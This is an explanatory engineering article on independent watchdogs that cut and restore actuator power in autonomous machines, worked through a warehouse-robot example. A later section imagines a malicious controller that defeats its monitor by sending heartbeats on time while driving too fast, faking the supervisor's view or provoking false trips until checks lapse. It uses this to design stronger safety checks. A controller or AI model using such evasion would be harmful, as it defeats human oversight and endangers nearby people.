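# Simple independent watchdogs for releasing actuator power in autonomous machines

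## What does a watchdog that controls actuator power do?

A watchdog for actuator power is a small safety device in an autonomous machine, separate from the main computer. Actuators are the parts that produce movement. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, gives motors, solenoids and hydraulic or pneumatic cylinders as examples. The watchdog can cut off the energy that drives these parts, and it keeps that energy off until it has checked the machine's condition and a person has approved the restart. The controller handles steering and planning. It is a complex system and often a learned one, meaning that engineers trained it on data instead of writing out its rules.

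"Watchdog" also has an older, narrower use, for a timer that acts unless a computer signals it in time. In some versions, the computer must also answer a question correctly. Such a watchdog timer is meant for recovery and typically resets a hung computer so that work can continue, as In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* explains. A watchdog for actuator power may contain a watchdog timer, but its purpose is nearly the opposite, to keep a machine stopped until there is good reason to let it move.

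### A stopped robot

In an invented example, a wheeled warehouse robot weighs 400 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. A learned controller chooses its route and speed. Springs press its brakes shut and electric power holds them open, so the brakes close whenever they lose power. At top speed the robot has ½ × 400 × 1.5² = 450 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 46 kg sack that has fallen one metre.

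A robot has stopped in an aisle after a fault. Nobody knows the cause yet, other robots are queuing behind it, and the shift supervisor wants it moving again.

### Two kinds of power

The robot's battery powers the computers, sensors and radio, as well as the motors and brakes. Only the motors can drive 400 kg into somebody's legs. If the watchdog cuts actuator power alone, the robot can no longer drive, while its computers can still record the fault, report the robot's position and respond to the watchdog's checks. Cutting all power would stop the robot just as well, but it could erase data the computers had not yet saved, and someone would have to wait for them to boot before finding out anything.

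Because the two are separate, the watchdog can also stop the robot without any action by the controller. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes how this works in a common type of motor drive. A frequency inverter turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off in a rapid pattern. A microprocessor generates the pattern, and small light-based links called optocouplers can carry it to the transistors. A switch in a very small safety circuit can disable a very large motor by removing the optocouplers' supply voltage. The pattern then no longer reaches the transistors, so the motor produces no torque, even if the microprocessor keeps generating the pattern. According to Werner and colleagues, electrical noise cannot accidentally replace the missing signal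 because the pattern is too complex to arise at random.

All this assumes that the unpowered machine is in a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm. Werner and colleagues state the same assumption for their example circuits. It is reasonable for a robot on a level floor with its brakes engaged, but not for a raised load held up only by a motor.

### Trip, reset, release and start

People often run together four events that the watchdog has to keep apart.

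| Event | What happens | Actuator power afterwards | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | The watchdog cuts actuator power | Off | Brakes to a halt |
| Reset | Someone cancels the trip, which permits a restart | Off | Stands still |
| Release | The watchdog restores power, after its checks have passed and a person has approved | On | Stands still |
| Start of motion | The controller commands a movement | On | Drives |

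Conventional machinery already separates reset from start. Under ISO's rules, an emergency stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. The reset itself must not start the machine. Werner and colleagues add that the reset must take place where the stop command was given, so that the person can check that the danger zone is clear. The watchdog adds a release stage between reset and start, in which it can test the machine while the machine still cannot move.

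The distinction between release and start matters more for an autonomous machine than for a lathe, which waits for someone to press a button. The robot's controller issues its own movement commands and keeps running while the watchdog is tripped. It may still have an unfinished delivery in memory and be commanding 1.5 m/s. If the watchdog restores power then, the robot sets off at once, even if the supervisor only meant to clear an alarm. A sensible design would therefore block release while the controller is commanding any movement, and would require a fresh start command after release.

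### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to actuator power:

- Category 0 is the immediate removal of power. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop, in which the actuators keep their power until the machine has halted and then lose it.
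- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

*Stop Categories*, a page by the robot arm maker Universal Robots, applies the same scheme to a robot. In a category 2 stop, the arm stays on its planned path as it halts, and its drives remain powered. This is convenient for a short pause, but it cannot serve as a trip because the controller could still move the arm. Emergency stops cannot use category 2 either, and Werner and colleagues give categories 0 and 1 as the only permitted choices.

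Safe Torque Off (STO) is the drive function that corresponds to category 0. When STO is active, the motor receives no power that could turn it. The blocked optocouplers described above are one way to do this, and a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) in the supply line is another.

Safe torque off (STO) does not brake a motor, so a motor without a separate brake coasts to a halt. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a drive maker's manual, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while the motor coasts. STO also does not hold a load up against gravity. Certain combinations of two simultaneous faults in the power circuit can still make the motor shaft jerk briefly, but not keep turning. Dangerous voltage may remain on the motor terminals, so a technician who opens the robot for repair also needs an isolating switch.

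On the warehouse robot, the spring-applied brakes supply the missing braking. If they slow it by 1.5 m/s every second, which is a plausible assumption, the robot needs one second and 0.75 m to stop from top speed. If the watchdog also needs 0.2 seconds to register a violation and cut the power, the robot covers another 0.3 m before the brakes start to slow it. Werner and colleagues make the same point about position limits, which designers have to set short of the real boundary to leave room for the overrun.

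A category 1 stop is usually gentler and can be quicker, since the motors do the braking. But it relies on the drive, which may be what has failed. In the simplest version, a timer activates STO a fixed time after the stop command. Nothing checks during the delay that the machine is slowing down, and Werner and colleagues note that in the worst case the motor could even accelerate. With a one-second delay and no braking, the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 m at full speed before its brakes closed. A better version monitors the deceleration and activates STO as soon as the speed departs from the expected curve. When the fault lies in the motor control and its cause is unknown, which Werner and colleagues say is often the case, there is usually no alternative to STO.

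### Faults, and how engineers count them

Safety engineers sort faults by origin. A random fault is wear or breakage that occurs in one unit at an unpredictable time, such as an oscillator that sticks. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design, so every copy of the product has it. A typical example is a software pointer that runs past the end of an array.

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for random faults, and the right measure depends on how often the safety function has to act. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the safety standards for machine controls, sets the dividing line at one demand a year. For functions that act once a year or less, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, where 0.01 means that the function fails once in every hundred times it is needed. For functions that act more often, which includes nearly everything in machinery,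 they use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

Two grading scales use these measures. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4, and each level is ten times stricter than the one below. SIL 2 corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The Performance Level (PL), which is more common in machine building, runs from a to e, and PL d covers the same range as SIL 2.

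A fleet of a hundred robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates 500,000 hours a year. The operator should expect about one dangerous watchdog failure every two years if every watchdog just meets the weaker end of PL d, and about one every twenty years at the stronger end. A dangerous failure leaves the watchdog unable to trip when it should, but nobody is hurt unless the robot also does something hazardous before anyone finds and repairs the failure.

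The level a machine needs depends on the risk. DGUV describes a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. For the warehouse robot, the first two answers are probably yes if staff pick goods in the same aisles. The third is arguable, since anyone who has seen the robot coming can dodge it at 1.5 m/s.

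These rates are of little use for assessing systematic faults. A design error does not wear in or out, and adding up component failure rates will not reveal it. The standards instead set requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the system. These requirements become stricter as the required level rises. According to DGUV, software accounts for a large share of systematic faults, which is one reason to consider a safety device with very little software.

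Coverage is the share of hazardous situations that a monitor detects and prevents from causing harm, so a monitor that deals with 90 out of 100 has a coverage of 90%. (The standards use the similar term "diagnostic coverage" more narrowly, for how well a safety system's self-tests find its own dangerous faults.) A monitor can meet a high Performance Level and still have low coverage. If the robot's watchdog measures only wheel speed and meets PL d, it will very dependably cut the power when the robot goes too fast, but it will do nothing when the robot drives at a permitted 0.8 m/s into the foot of a ladder with someone on it.

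### Old parts, and three claims about them

Little in the device is new, since it closely resembles the watchdog timer and three other mechanisms. A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action to avert or end a danger, and the stop stays in force until someone resets it. A restart interlock prevents a stopped machine from starting again until a set condition holds. NORD's *Functional Safety*, a drive maker's product page, mentions Safe Torque Off as a way to provide one. A runtime monitor observes a running system and intervenes when the system breaks a limit.

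Commercial drives already contain something close to a runtime monitor. Werner and colleagues describe drives in which an ordinary motor control, with no special safety engineering, runs the motor, while an added monitoring section compares the motor's movement with set limits and intervenes when the motor exceeds them. The watchdog applies the same separation of control and monitoring to a whole autonomous machine, and adds the checks and the human approval required before power is restored.

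Whether the combination is a good idea depends on three claims. No published study appears to have tested the complete device against the main alternative, a redundant architecture, in which two or more channels perform the same safety function so that the function survives if one channel fails. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of the device's parts and from neighbouring fields.

A watchdog should arguably be simple, because engineers have a realistic chance of examining everything a device with few inputs and few internal states can do, which nobody can manage for a learned controller. But the same simplicity may cause the watchdog to miss some faults.

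The watchdog should also be independent of the controller, so that a single fault does not disable both. A separate circuit board is not enough, because the two might still share a battery, a clock or a sensor, or be designed around the same wrong assumption about where people walk.

A person should approve the release, because a supervisor can look under the chassis and see a hand that the robot's sensors miss. But she also has other robots waiting, and if the last fifty trips were all false alarms, she may approve this release from her desk without checking.

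## How is the device built, and what makes it independent?

### From battery to motor

In the warehouse robot, motor current flows from the battery through a fuse and a contactor to the motor drives. Of these parts, the watchdog controls only the contactor.

A contactor contains an electromagnet, the coil, which pulls heavy contacts together against a spring. When the coil loses its current, the spring pushes the contacts apart. The watchdog must therefore keep the coil energised for as long as the robot is allowed to move. The coil needs only a few watts, while the contacts can carry a hundred amperes or more. The brakes must draw their power through the same contactor, because if they ran off the computers' supply, a trip would leave them released and the robot would coast.

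The motorised back-support exoskeleton in *Levio* (2026) has a path of this kind. The contactor comes directly after the battery, and a small converter upstream of the contactor feeds its coil at 12 V. The emergency-stop switch in the coil line is normally closed, meaning it conducts until someone presses it, so a broken wire has the same effect as a press. After the contactor, the path splits into two motor branches and a third branch for the computer and sensors, so pressing the button also switches off the computer. In *The Grasp Reset Mechanism* (2024), the emergency stop of a machine for robot grasping trials cuts only the motor power and leaves the computers on, as the warehouse robot's watchdog should.

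Many drives have a Safe Torque Off input, usually with two separate channels, that can take the contactor's place. The watchdog then holds a signal on this input instead of keeping current in the contactor's coil, and the drive blocks torque when the signal disappears.

Interrupting the speed command is riskier than interrupting the power. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes a small self-driving car with a relay that can disconnect the throttle signal and does so automatically if the car loses power. This is safe only if the motor controller treats a missing signal as a stop. *OpenPodcar* (Camara, Waltham and colleagues, 2022) describes a mobility scooter converted into a self-driving vehicle. On its throttle, about 2.5 V means standstill and 0 V means full speed in reverse, so a broken signal wire could send the vehicle backwards.

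### Welded contacts

Contacts spark when they open under load, and the rush of current into a drive's empty capacitors can melt them as they close. If the contacts weld together, the spring can no longer separate them, and the motors keep their power even after the watchdog switches off the coil.

A small extra contact, called the feedback contact, shows whether the main contacts have opened, because a mechanical link lets it close only when they are open. After every trip, the watchdog checks that the feedback contact has closed, and it does not release actuator power if the contact is still open.

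By then, the trip has already failed. The weld stays hidden until the watchdog next tries to open the contactor, so it could go unnoticed for a month on a robot that trips once a month. Opening the contactor at the start of every shift would shorten that to a few hours. The watchdog needs something else to switch off to stop the robot despite a weld, such as a second contactor in series or the drive's Safe Torque Off input.

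### When the watchdog loses its own supply

If the contactor instead stayed closed by itself and opened only when the watchdog sent a pulse, a watchdog with a flat battery, a blown fuse or a broken output wire could never trip. Nobody would notice the fault until the watchdog was needed, although this design would save a little energy and avoid stops caused by loose connectors.

If the watchdog must keep the contactor's coil energised, each of these faults opens the contactor. Camara and colleagues use the same principle for the dead man's handle on their vehicle, a button that a person has to hold down for the vehicle to move. The relay behind it drops out whenever it loses its signals, including when the safety system itself has failed. The drawback is that every fault in the watchdog's wiring stops the robot, although the operator can at least see from the stop that something needs repair.

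Two partial failures require separate protection. First, a sagging supply may disturb the watchdog's processor while the contactor remains closed, because a relay typically needs much less voltage to stay closed than to close. The watchdog therefore needs a circuit that trips below a set voltage. Second, the processor may freeze with its output switched on. A common remedy is to power the coil through a circuit that passes only a rapidly alternating signal, so an output frozen high or low leaves the coil unpowered.

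### The latch

The device must stay tripped after the cause of the trip has cleared. With only a plain switch in the coil line, the contactor would close again as soon as the switch did. The latch prevents this by keeping the contactor open.

In traditional relay wiring, the latch needs no software. The coil draws its current through a spare contact that opens and closes together with the main ones. Pressing the start button briefly bypasses the spare contact, which lets current reach the coil. The coil then closes all the contacts, and its current continues through the spare contact after the button is released. Any interruption of this current opens the contactor, which stays open after the interruption ends because the spare contact has opened too.

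A watchdog with a processor can achieve the same by always starting up in the tripped state, so it does not need to store a record of the trip that survives a power failure.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot whose safety logic stays latched after any stop until an operator has removed the cause and acknowledged the stop on a control panel. The robot also stands still if communication fails.

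### The release logic as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the conditions, or states, a device can be in and the events that move it between them. The watchdog needs four states. Actuator power is on in the "running" state, whether or not the robot is driving, and off in the other three.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any state, or start-up | Tripped | The controller's regular signal is late, the robot exceeds a limit, someone presses the emergency stop, or the watchdog finds a fault in itself. Start-up needs no further cause |
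| Tripped | Checked | A person has reset the trip by hand, the cause has gone, and the robot has passed the state check |
| Checked | Approved | A person presses the approval button while the check results are still valid |
| Approved | Running | The feedback contact still shows an open contactor, and the controller is commanding no movement. The watchdog then energises the coil |

The check result and the approval must both expire. If the supervisor approves release and then takes a phone call before anything happens, someone may walk up to the robot. The watchdog should return to "tripped" after perhaps 30 seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control, makes a related distinction between restarting software and recovering the physical state. Saved models and task estimates help with the restart, but the robot has to confirm them with fresh observations of itself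 and its surroundings before it reuses its old plans.

The table deliberately leaves out several transitions. The most important is from "tripped" to "running" at the controller's request, which exists in real hardware. *R4* (Waltham, Perrett et al., 2024) describes an open-source control board for medium-sized robots. Every half second, the board sends a short message called a heartbeat to the host computer over Wi-Fi and waits for one in return. If none arrives within one second, the board stops the motors. When the host's heartbeat returns, the board leaves this safe state by itself and restores the outputs that the host last set. A robot whose last command was to drive would start moving as soon as reception improved, perhaps while someone was bending over it. If the board detects that it has lost its Wi-Fi connection altogether, however, someone has to reset the microcontroller.

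Every trip of the watchdog has to last until someone acknowledges it, because people approach a stalled robot. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) calls this a "full stop" in its description of a neutrino detector's cooling plant. The plant also has "temporary stops", which end when their cause disappears. Both kinds override any automatic or manual request. Temporary stops are reasonable for equipment that nobody approaches just because it has stopped.

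A late signal must not restore power after the watchdog has cut it. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes an interface that lets a computer switch an electrosurgical unit, a device that cuts tissue with electric current. The computer renews its "on" command every 100 ms, and the command expires 500 ms after the last renewal. The interface checks for expiry on a regular schedule and whenever it processes a command, so a delayed renewal cannot revive an expired command.

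The watchdog must also respond only to a fresh press of the approval button after the check has passed. Otherwise, someone could tape the button down, and every trip would end in automatic release. Similarly, the surgical interface lets a person re-enable computer control only when all the foot pedals are up.

### How far the robot travels

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when its controller crashes, just after sending a heartbeat, and the drives continue to follow the last command. The watchdog waits 100 ms for the next heartbeat before it trips. In that time the robot travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m. It needs another 0.75 m to brake from top speed, so it travels 0.90 m before stopping.

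This is a best case. It leaves out the time the contactor takes to open and the brakes take to close. If these delays total 50 ms, the robot travels another 7.5 cm. The calculation also assumes an empty robot. Brakes that decelerate a 400 kg robot at 1.5 m/s² exert 600 newtons. With a 200 kg load, the same force decelerates the robot at only 1.0 m/s², and the braking distance grows to 1.13 m. With both corrections, the robot needs 1.35 m to stop, 50% more than in the best case. Worn brakes, a wet floor, a downhill ramp or a controller that accelerated the robot just before failing would add more.

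A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s also covers 1.65 m in the 1.1 seconds of the simple calculation, so the two have to be more than 2.5 m apart when the controller fails.

The largest omission is the case where the controller keeps sending heartbeats while it steers into a shelf. The timeout trips the watchdog only when heartbeats stop, so this case needs another trigger, and the 0.90 m figure does not apply to it.

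Car engineers use the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the longest time that may pass between a fault and its control without a hazard (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2023). If the empty robot has to stop within 1.5 m of where the fault occurred, braking uses half that distance, and the other half leaves 0.5 seconds to detect the fault and cut the power.

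Existing timeouts vary widely. Camara and colleagues' vehicle stops its motors unless a correctly formatted, time-stamped command arrives within 100 ms. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose radio emergency stop cuts power after 300 ms without a message. Both timeouts would fit within the half second. The R4 board's one-second default would not, since the warehouse robot would travel 1.5 m before its brakes began to close.

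A short timeout makes false trips more likely, because a delayed message can trigger one. The R4 board's one-second limit already leaves little room for lost messages, since its heartbeat is due only twice a second and travels over Wi-Fi. A 100 ms timeout needs a heartbeat every 20 to 50 ms, preferably over a wire.

### OpenPodcar2

In *OpenPodcar2*, Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the converted mobility scooter with new electronics around the R4 board. The scooter can carry a person at up to 15 km/h. According to the wiring tables, current flows from the battery through a 100 A fuse, a circuit breaker, the motor driver, a power relay and a 20 A fuse to the motor. As on the warehouse robot, the brake closes by itself when its coil receives no current.

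The power relay closes only when the experimenter squeezes a dead man's handle and the R4 board enables propulsion. The board disables propulsion when the heartbeat fails. Releasing the handle or losing the heartbeat therefore opens the relay and stops the motor.

Soni and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the handle is independent of the R4 board's firmware (the software built into the board). In the main text, they say that it is independent and breaks the power directly in hardware. In the hardware appendix, they say that the shutdown relies on the firmware, which reads a signal from the handle and switches a small relay that controls the power relay. If the appendix is right, a firmware crash that left the small relay switched on would also leave the motor powered after the experimenter let go. Waltham and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which the handle's relay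 circuit runs through a second relay under firmware control, so either the handle or the firmware could break the circuit. Anyone who wants to rely on the handle would have to trace the wiring on the actual board.

The wiring tables list two coil terminals and two power terminals for the power relay but no feedback contact, so none of the listed wiring would detect welded contacts. The relay cuts power only to propulsion. The steering motor has a separate 12 V supply and can still turn the front wheels after the watchdog trips.

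At 15 km/h, the vehicle would travel 4.2 m during a one-second heartbeat timeout. Soni and colleagues limit manual driving to 0.2 m/s because the motor driver overheats at high speed, and at that limit the vehicle would travel 20 cm. If the board behaves as Waltham and colleagues describe, the vehicle would also resume its last command when the link was restored, provided the experimenter was still squeezing the handle.

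These weak points don't make OpenPodcar2 a careless design. It is a research vehicle, a person is present whenever it moves, and its designers published enough detail for others to find the problems.

### ZeloS

*ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) describes a research vehicle of the same name from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which weighs 69 kg and is a little over a metre long. It has four drive modules, each with its own wheel, motors, computer and power supply. The modules report their status to a central software watchdog. If a module reports a motor or communication error, or a safety-relevant message does not arrive in time, the watchdog sends all four a stop command.

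A drive module also stops by itself when it receives no commands within its own timeout, so the vehicle still stops if the central computer fails and this disables the watchdog.

Safe Torque Off is a second layer, which Bohn and colleagues describe as independent of the first. A person can trigger it with a certified wireless emergency stop or a switch on the vehicle.

The two layers complement each other, but neither does everything the warehouse robot's watchdog does. The automatic layer depends on software in the vehicle's own computers, and the more independent layer acts only when a person notices the danger and presses a button. The timeouts would probably stop ZeloS if its planning software crashed, but if that software kept sending commands on time to drive into a wall, someone would have to press the button. A watchdog of the kind discussed here would connect automatic monitoring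 to the torque-removal path.

### Independence, resource by resource

Calling a watchdog "independent" means little without saying what it is independent of. A useful definition is that a watchdog is independent of a resource if no fault in that resource can both make the controller dangerous and keep the watchdog from tripping. Designers can check this for each resource in turn.

| Resource | How sharing it can defeat the watchdog | What independence requires |
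|---|---|---|
| Supply | A voltage dip confuses both processors while the contactor stays closed | A separate regulator and a trip on low voltage |
| Clock | The shared clock stops, so the timeout never runs out | A separate oscillator |
| Sensors | A wheel sensor that is stuck at zero hides excessive speed from both | A separate sensor for each quantity that the watchdog limits |
| Software | The same bug in a shared library freezes both | No common code or operating system |
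| Network | The controller's own network carries commands that reset the trip | Separate wires for reset and approval |
| Maintenance access | One faulty update changes both | Separate tools and permissions |
| Design team | Both designs rest on the same wrong assumption | A separate specification, or at least an outside review |

An independent watchdog can still share a battery with the controller, because a dead battery stops the motors and closes the brakes. The definition rules out a shared regulator whose voltage can sag enough to disturb the watchdog without releasing the contactor.

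Software independence is among the easier kinds to achieve. In the surgical interface described above, the loop that samples the pedals and switches the relays runs every 10 ms and makes no calls to ROS, the common software framework for robots, so the pedals keep working when the host computer is disconnected. The designers report their timings as design values, which they did not measure as guarantees.

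Sensors are harder to make independent, because each extra one costs money and needs calibration. A separate speed sensor on one wheel is cheap, but a second, independent system for detecting people costs far more and would bring back much of the complexity that the watchdog was supposed to avoid. In the humanoid robot study, the designers added an obstacle stop based on the robot's own laser scanner but left it out of their safety case, partly because they had not established its independence. Including the stop without relying on it in the safety case seems the right approach.

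Designers must also choose how closely to connect the watchdog to the controller's processor. Abella and colleagues discuss this choice for a "safety island", a small, dependable processor that supervises a powerful one. An island connected directly to the large processor's internal data lines can observe almost everything and react almost immediately, but engineers have to redesign it for each processor. They can reuse an island that has only standard interfaces, but it observes less and reacts more slowly. Abella and colleagues favour putting the two processors on separate pieces of silicon in one package, which helps keep a fault in one from spreading to the other.

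Abella and colleagues want their island to diagnose errors and keep the large processor working. The warehouse robot needs only a looser connection because its watchdog just has to determine whether the motors may have power, and wheel speed matters more for that than the contents of the processor's memory.

Of the rows in the table, the design team's independence is the hardest to verify. Two groups in different buildings may have read the same site survey and both assumed from it that staff never enter aisle 7, and a circuit diagram would not show that shared assumption.

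### When the controller can overrule the watchdog

Suppose the watchdog stops the robot whenever it comes within half a metre of an obstacle. It stops the robot at a gap with 40 cm to spare on either side, although the controller could have driven through safely. After the tenth such stop, an engineer adds a message that the controller can send to the watchdog to mark a particular gap as safe.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the command override anti-pattern, meaning a common solution that defeats its own purpose. He calls the controller the "doer" and the watchdog the "checker". Separating them is attractive because only the checker needs the expensive development process that safety standards require. But if the doer can overrule the checker, a fault in the doer can switch off the protection against that fault. The doer then needs the expensive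 process too, which removes the benefit of separating them. The sound alternatives are to accept the unnecessary stops or to give the watchdog a finer rule of its own, which makes the watchdog more complex.

Koopman's argument also applies to controllers that still send a heartbeat or pass a health check. A timer routine may produce the heartbeat, and it can keep running after most of the other software has crashed, although designers often assume that a failing controller will stop sending it. A controller that passes a health check is working as designed, but the design itself may be unsafe.

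To find such holes, Koopman proposes imagining that the controller is malicious, knows every detail of the design, and will try to compromise safety in the worst way it can. If it could succeed, the controller is relevant to safety, and its developers have to treat it accordingly. Anyone who claims that this would never happen in practice needs strong evidence.

Designers can assume that the controller has intentions without believing it. The assumption lets them search for faults without first estimating how likely they are, and such estimates are particularly weak for a learned controller.

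On the warehouse robot, a malicious controller could send heartbeats on time while driving too fast, so the watchdog has to measure speed with its own sensor. The controller could also keep the robot still during the check and make it lunge as soon as power returned, so the watchdog should limit speed and acceleration most tightly just after releasing power. If the supervisor's screen gets its picture from the controller, the controller could falsely show her an empty aisle. It could also provoke false trips until she stopped checking before approving.

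The R4 board has a more direct weakness, because one of its host commands sets the state of the dead man's relay. The host might therefore be able to override the handle on OpenPodcar2. The handle's wiring is unresolved, and if it physically breaks the circuit, it would still work whatever the host commanded. On ZeloS, a malicious planner could satisfy the software watchdog by sending messages on time, but the description gives the planner no role in the separate path that removes torque.

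No realistic watchdog passes the test completely. An adversarial controller could, for example, push over a ladder at a speed the watchdog permits. Taken literally, the test would therefore classify every controller as safety-relevant, which is probably correct. In practice, the test is useful for listing the harms the watchdog cannot prevent, so that the designers have to prevent them another way or admit that they are trusting the controller.

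### Protecting the watchdog from people

The same questions arise when the attacker is a person with access to the robot's network. Attackers have targeted industrial safety controllers before, so the watchdog needs protection even if its circuit is sound.

The watchdog should accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and only while someone is operating a physical switch on the device. Unlike the controller, which is updated often and over the air, the watchdog should need updates so rarely that sending a technician is no great burden.

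The configuration is easier to overlook because a small change to it looks harmless. If someone changes the timeout from 100 ms to 10 seconds, the robot travels 15 m instead of 15 cm before the watchdog trips, even though all the hardware still works. The controller and the fleet software may read the settings but should be unable to change them. The watchdog can also show a short code computed from its settings, which a technician compares with the approved code.

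The reset channel and the approval that follows it determine who can restore the robot's power. The R4 board adds a checksum to its messages, which detects accidental corruption but does not prove who sent them. The rescue robot's emergency stop can both cut and restore power by radio. Its developers switched it a thousand times in each of five situations, including one through a building wall, and found that it worked reliably. A rescue robot may need its power restored by radio, but in a warehouse this would let someone restore power to a robot they cannot see. A button wired to the robot is harder to attack and harder to press from the wrong place.

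## How does the watchdog challenge the machine's state?

A challenge requires the machine to prove something about its condition before the watchdog keeps actuator power on or restores it. The heartbeat and the state check between reset and release are both challenges. Challenges differ mainly in what a correct answer proves. It may prove only that a processor is working, or that the brakes have closed, or that the path ahead is empty, and the cost rises roughly in that order.

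### Signals on time

A plain heartbeat restarts a countdown in the watchdog, which trips if the countdown runs out. According to *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, this catches a program stuck in a loop and an interrupt routine that does not return in time.

A program can also fail by finishing too early. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller runs ten subroutines in a 50 ms cycle and sends a pulse at the end. After a fault, it skips five of them, including the one that reads the obstacle sensor, and finishes in 25 ms. The plain countdown never reaches zero, so it doesn't trip. A windowed timer does, because it also rejects pulses that arrive too early, for example less than 40 ms after the previous one. But it would still accept a cycle that skipped one short subroutine or ran all ten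 in the wrong order.

To detect subroutines running in the wrong order, programmers can have each one write its own code word into a list. At the end of the cycle, the program compares the list with the correct one and sends the pulse only if they match. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits the diagnostic coverage that designers may claim for each method. According to Analog Devices, the limit is low for a plain timer, medium for a windowed one and high for timing combined with a check of the order. These ratings cover only faults in the program's sequence. If a design departs from the standard's methods, its makers have to insert faults deliberately to confirm the coverage they claim.

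All of this assumes that the right part of the software sends the pulse, so Koopman's objection to heartbeats also applies to windowed timers. A timer interrupt, a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals, sends pulses on time even while the route planner is stuck. Programmers can avoid this by having the software send the pulse only at the end of the main cycle, after it compares the code words. But the controller is still checking itself, so a fault in the comparison could let a bad cycle through.

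### Questions that need a calculation

Because every pulse is the same, a faulty circuit that oscillates at the right rate could produce acceptable pulses. A question-and-answer watchdog requires a different signal each time. It sends the processor a number, the processor calculates a reply by a fixed rule, and the watchdog compares that reply with the result it calculated itself. A wrong, early or late reply counts as a failure.

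The MAX42500, a watchdog chip from Analog Devices, keeps the number in an eight-bit register. Each update shifts all the bits one place to the left and fills the empty place on the right with a new bit, which is determined by the polynomial x⁸ + x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + 1. On the usual reading, the new bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits in positions 8, 6, 5 and 4, counted from the right, are 1.

Suppose the register holds 178, which is 10110010 in binary:

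1. Bits 8, 6, 5 and 4 are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Three of them are 1, so the new bit is 1.
2. The shift drops the leading 1 and leaves 0110010 with an empty place on the right.
3. With the new bit, the result is 01100101, or 101 in decimal.

The processor must return 101 within the time window. In the next round the register starts from 101 and the correct reply is 203, so a processor that repeats its last answer fails. The sequence runs through every value from 1 to 255 before it repeats.

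A correct reply proves that the processor can still read, calculate and write. The code words prove somewhat less, since comparing two lists requires only a yes-or-no decision. A correct reply does not prove that the route planner is working, because the rule takes only a few lines of code, which an interrupt routine could run while the rest of the software is stuck.

The challenge is a better test if the controller must run its safety-critical code to produce the reply. The MicroAutoBox II supports this. It is made by dSPACE, a company whose computers car makers use to test new functions. Its challenge-response unit sits on hardware separate from the main processor, and developers can write their own test routines for it. The unit supports up to 14 monitors at once, with up to 16 challenge and response values. On the warehouse robot, such a monitor could feed the controller's speed-limiting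 subroutine an invented speed of 1.8 m/s and check that it replies with a braking command. Sixteen test values cover very little of what the subroutine will encounter, but they do run the real code. The unit also periodically tests the monitoring functions themselves.

According to an engineer's blog post, *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a working group of German car makers developed E-Gas, a three-level monitoring scheme for engines with an electronic accelerator pedal. Level 1 runs the engine. Level 2 checks level 1's inputs and outputs. Level 3 checks the processor by question and answer and can trigger a reaction on its own. Texas Instruments describes level 3 as an additional external element and shows levels 1 and 2 running on two processing units of the same chip.

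In this scheme, level 2 must detect excess engine torque, and a correct answer at level 3 shows that the chip is fit to run level 2. On the warehouse robot, the watchdog measures speed with its own sensor and does not depend on any check inside the controller. The question-and-answer test is therefore less important there, although it may trip the robot before a failing processor makes it exceed a limit.

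Two of the guidelines in *EGAS Architecture Concept* apply directly to the robot. Engineers should test the redundant shutoff paths in every driving cycle, which is similar to opening the robot's contactor at the start of every shift. They should also treat a fault first as assumed and then as confirmed, which can mean waiting for a second wrong answer so that a single garbled message doesn't cause a false trip. With an exchange every 50 ms, the robot travels 7.5 cm at top speed during the wait.

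### Sensors for the physical state

A controller can answer every question correctly while the robot rolls down a ramp with a jammed brake. To rule that out, the watchdog needs sensors of its own. Suppose the warehouse robot also has an arm for lifting boxes. Before release, the watchdog might check four conditions:

| Condition | Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
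| Zero speed | A wheel sensor gives no pulses for two seconds | The robot is creeping downhill | The wheels are locked and the robot is sliding |
| Brakes on | A switch on each brake closes when the pads meet the disc | A brake has jammed open | Oil on the pads |
| Arm stowed | A switch in the arm's cradle closes | The arm is still out over the aisle | The arm is in its cradle but grips a box that sticks out |
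| Area clear | A separate laser scanner finds nothing within two metres at shin height | Someone is standing in front of the robot | Someone is reaching under the chassis from above |

A dead wheel sensor gives no pulses, so the watchdog could mistake it for a working sensor on a stationary wheel. The watchdog can tell the two apart when it trips, because a working sensor on a machine moving at 1.5 m/s will show the speed falling to zero over about a second. If the sensor was already giving no pulses while the controller was commanding movement, the watchdog should refuse release.

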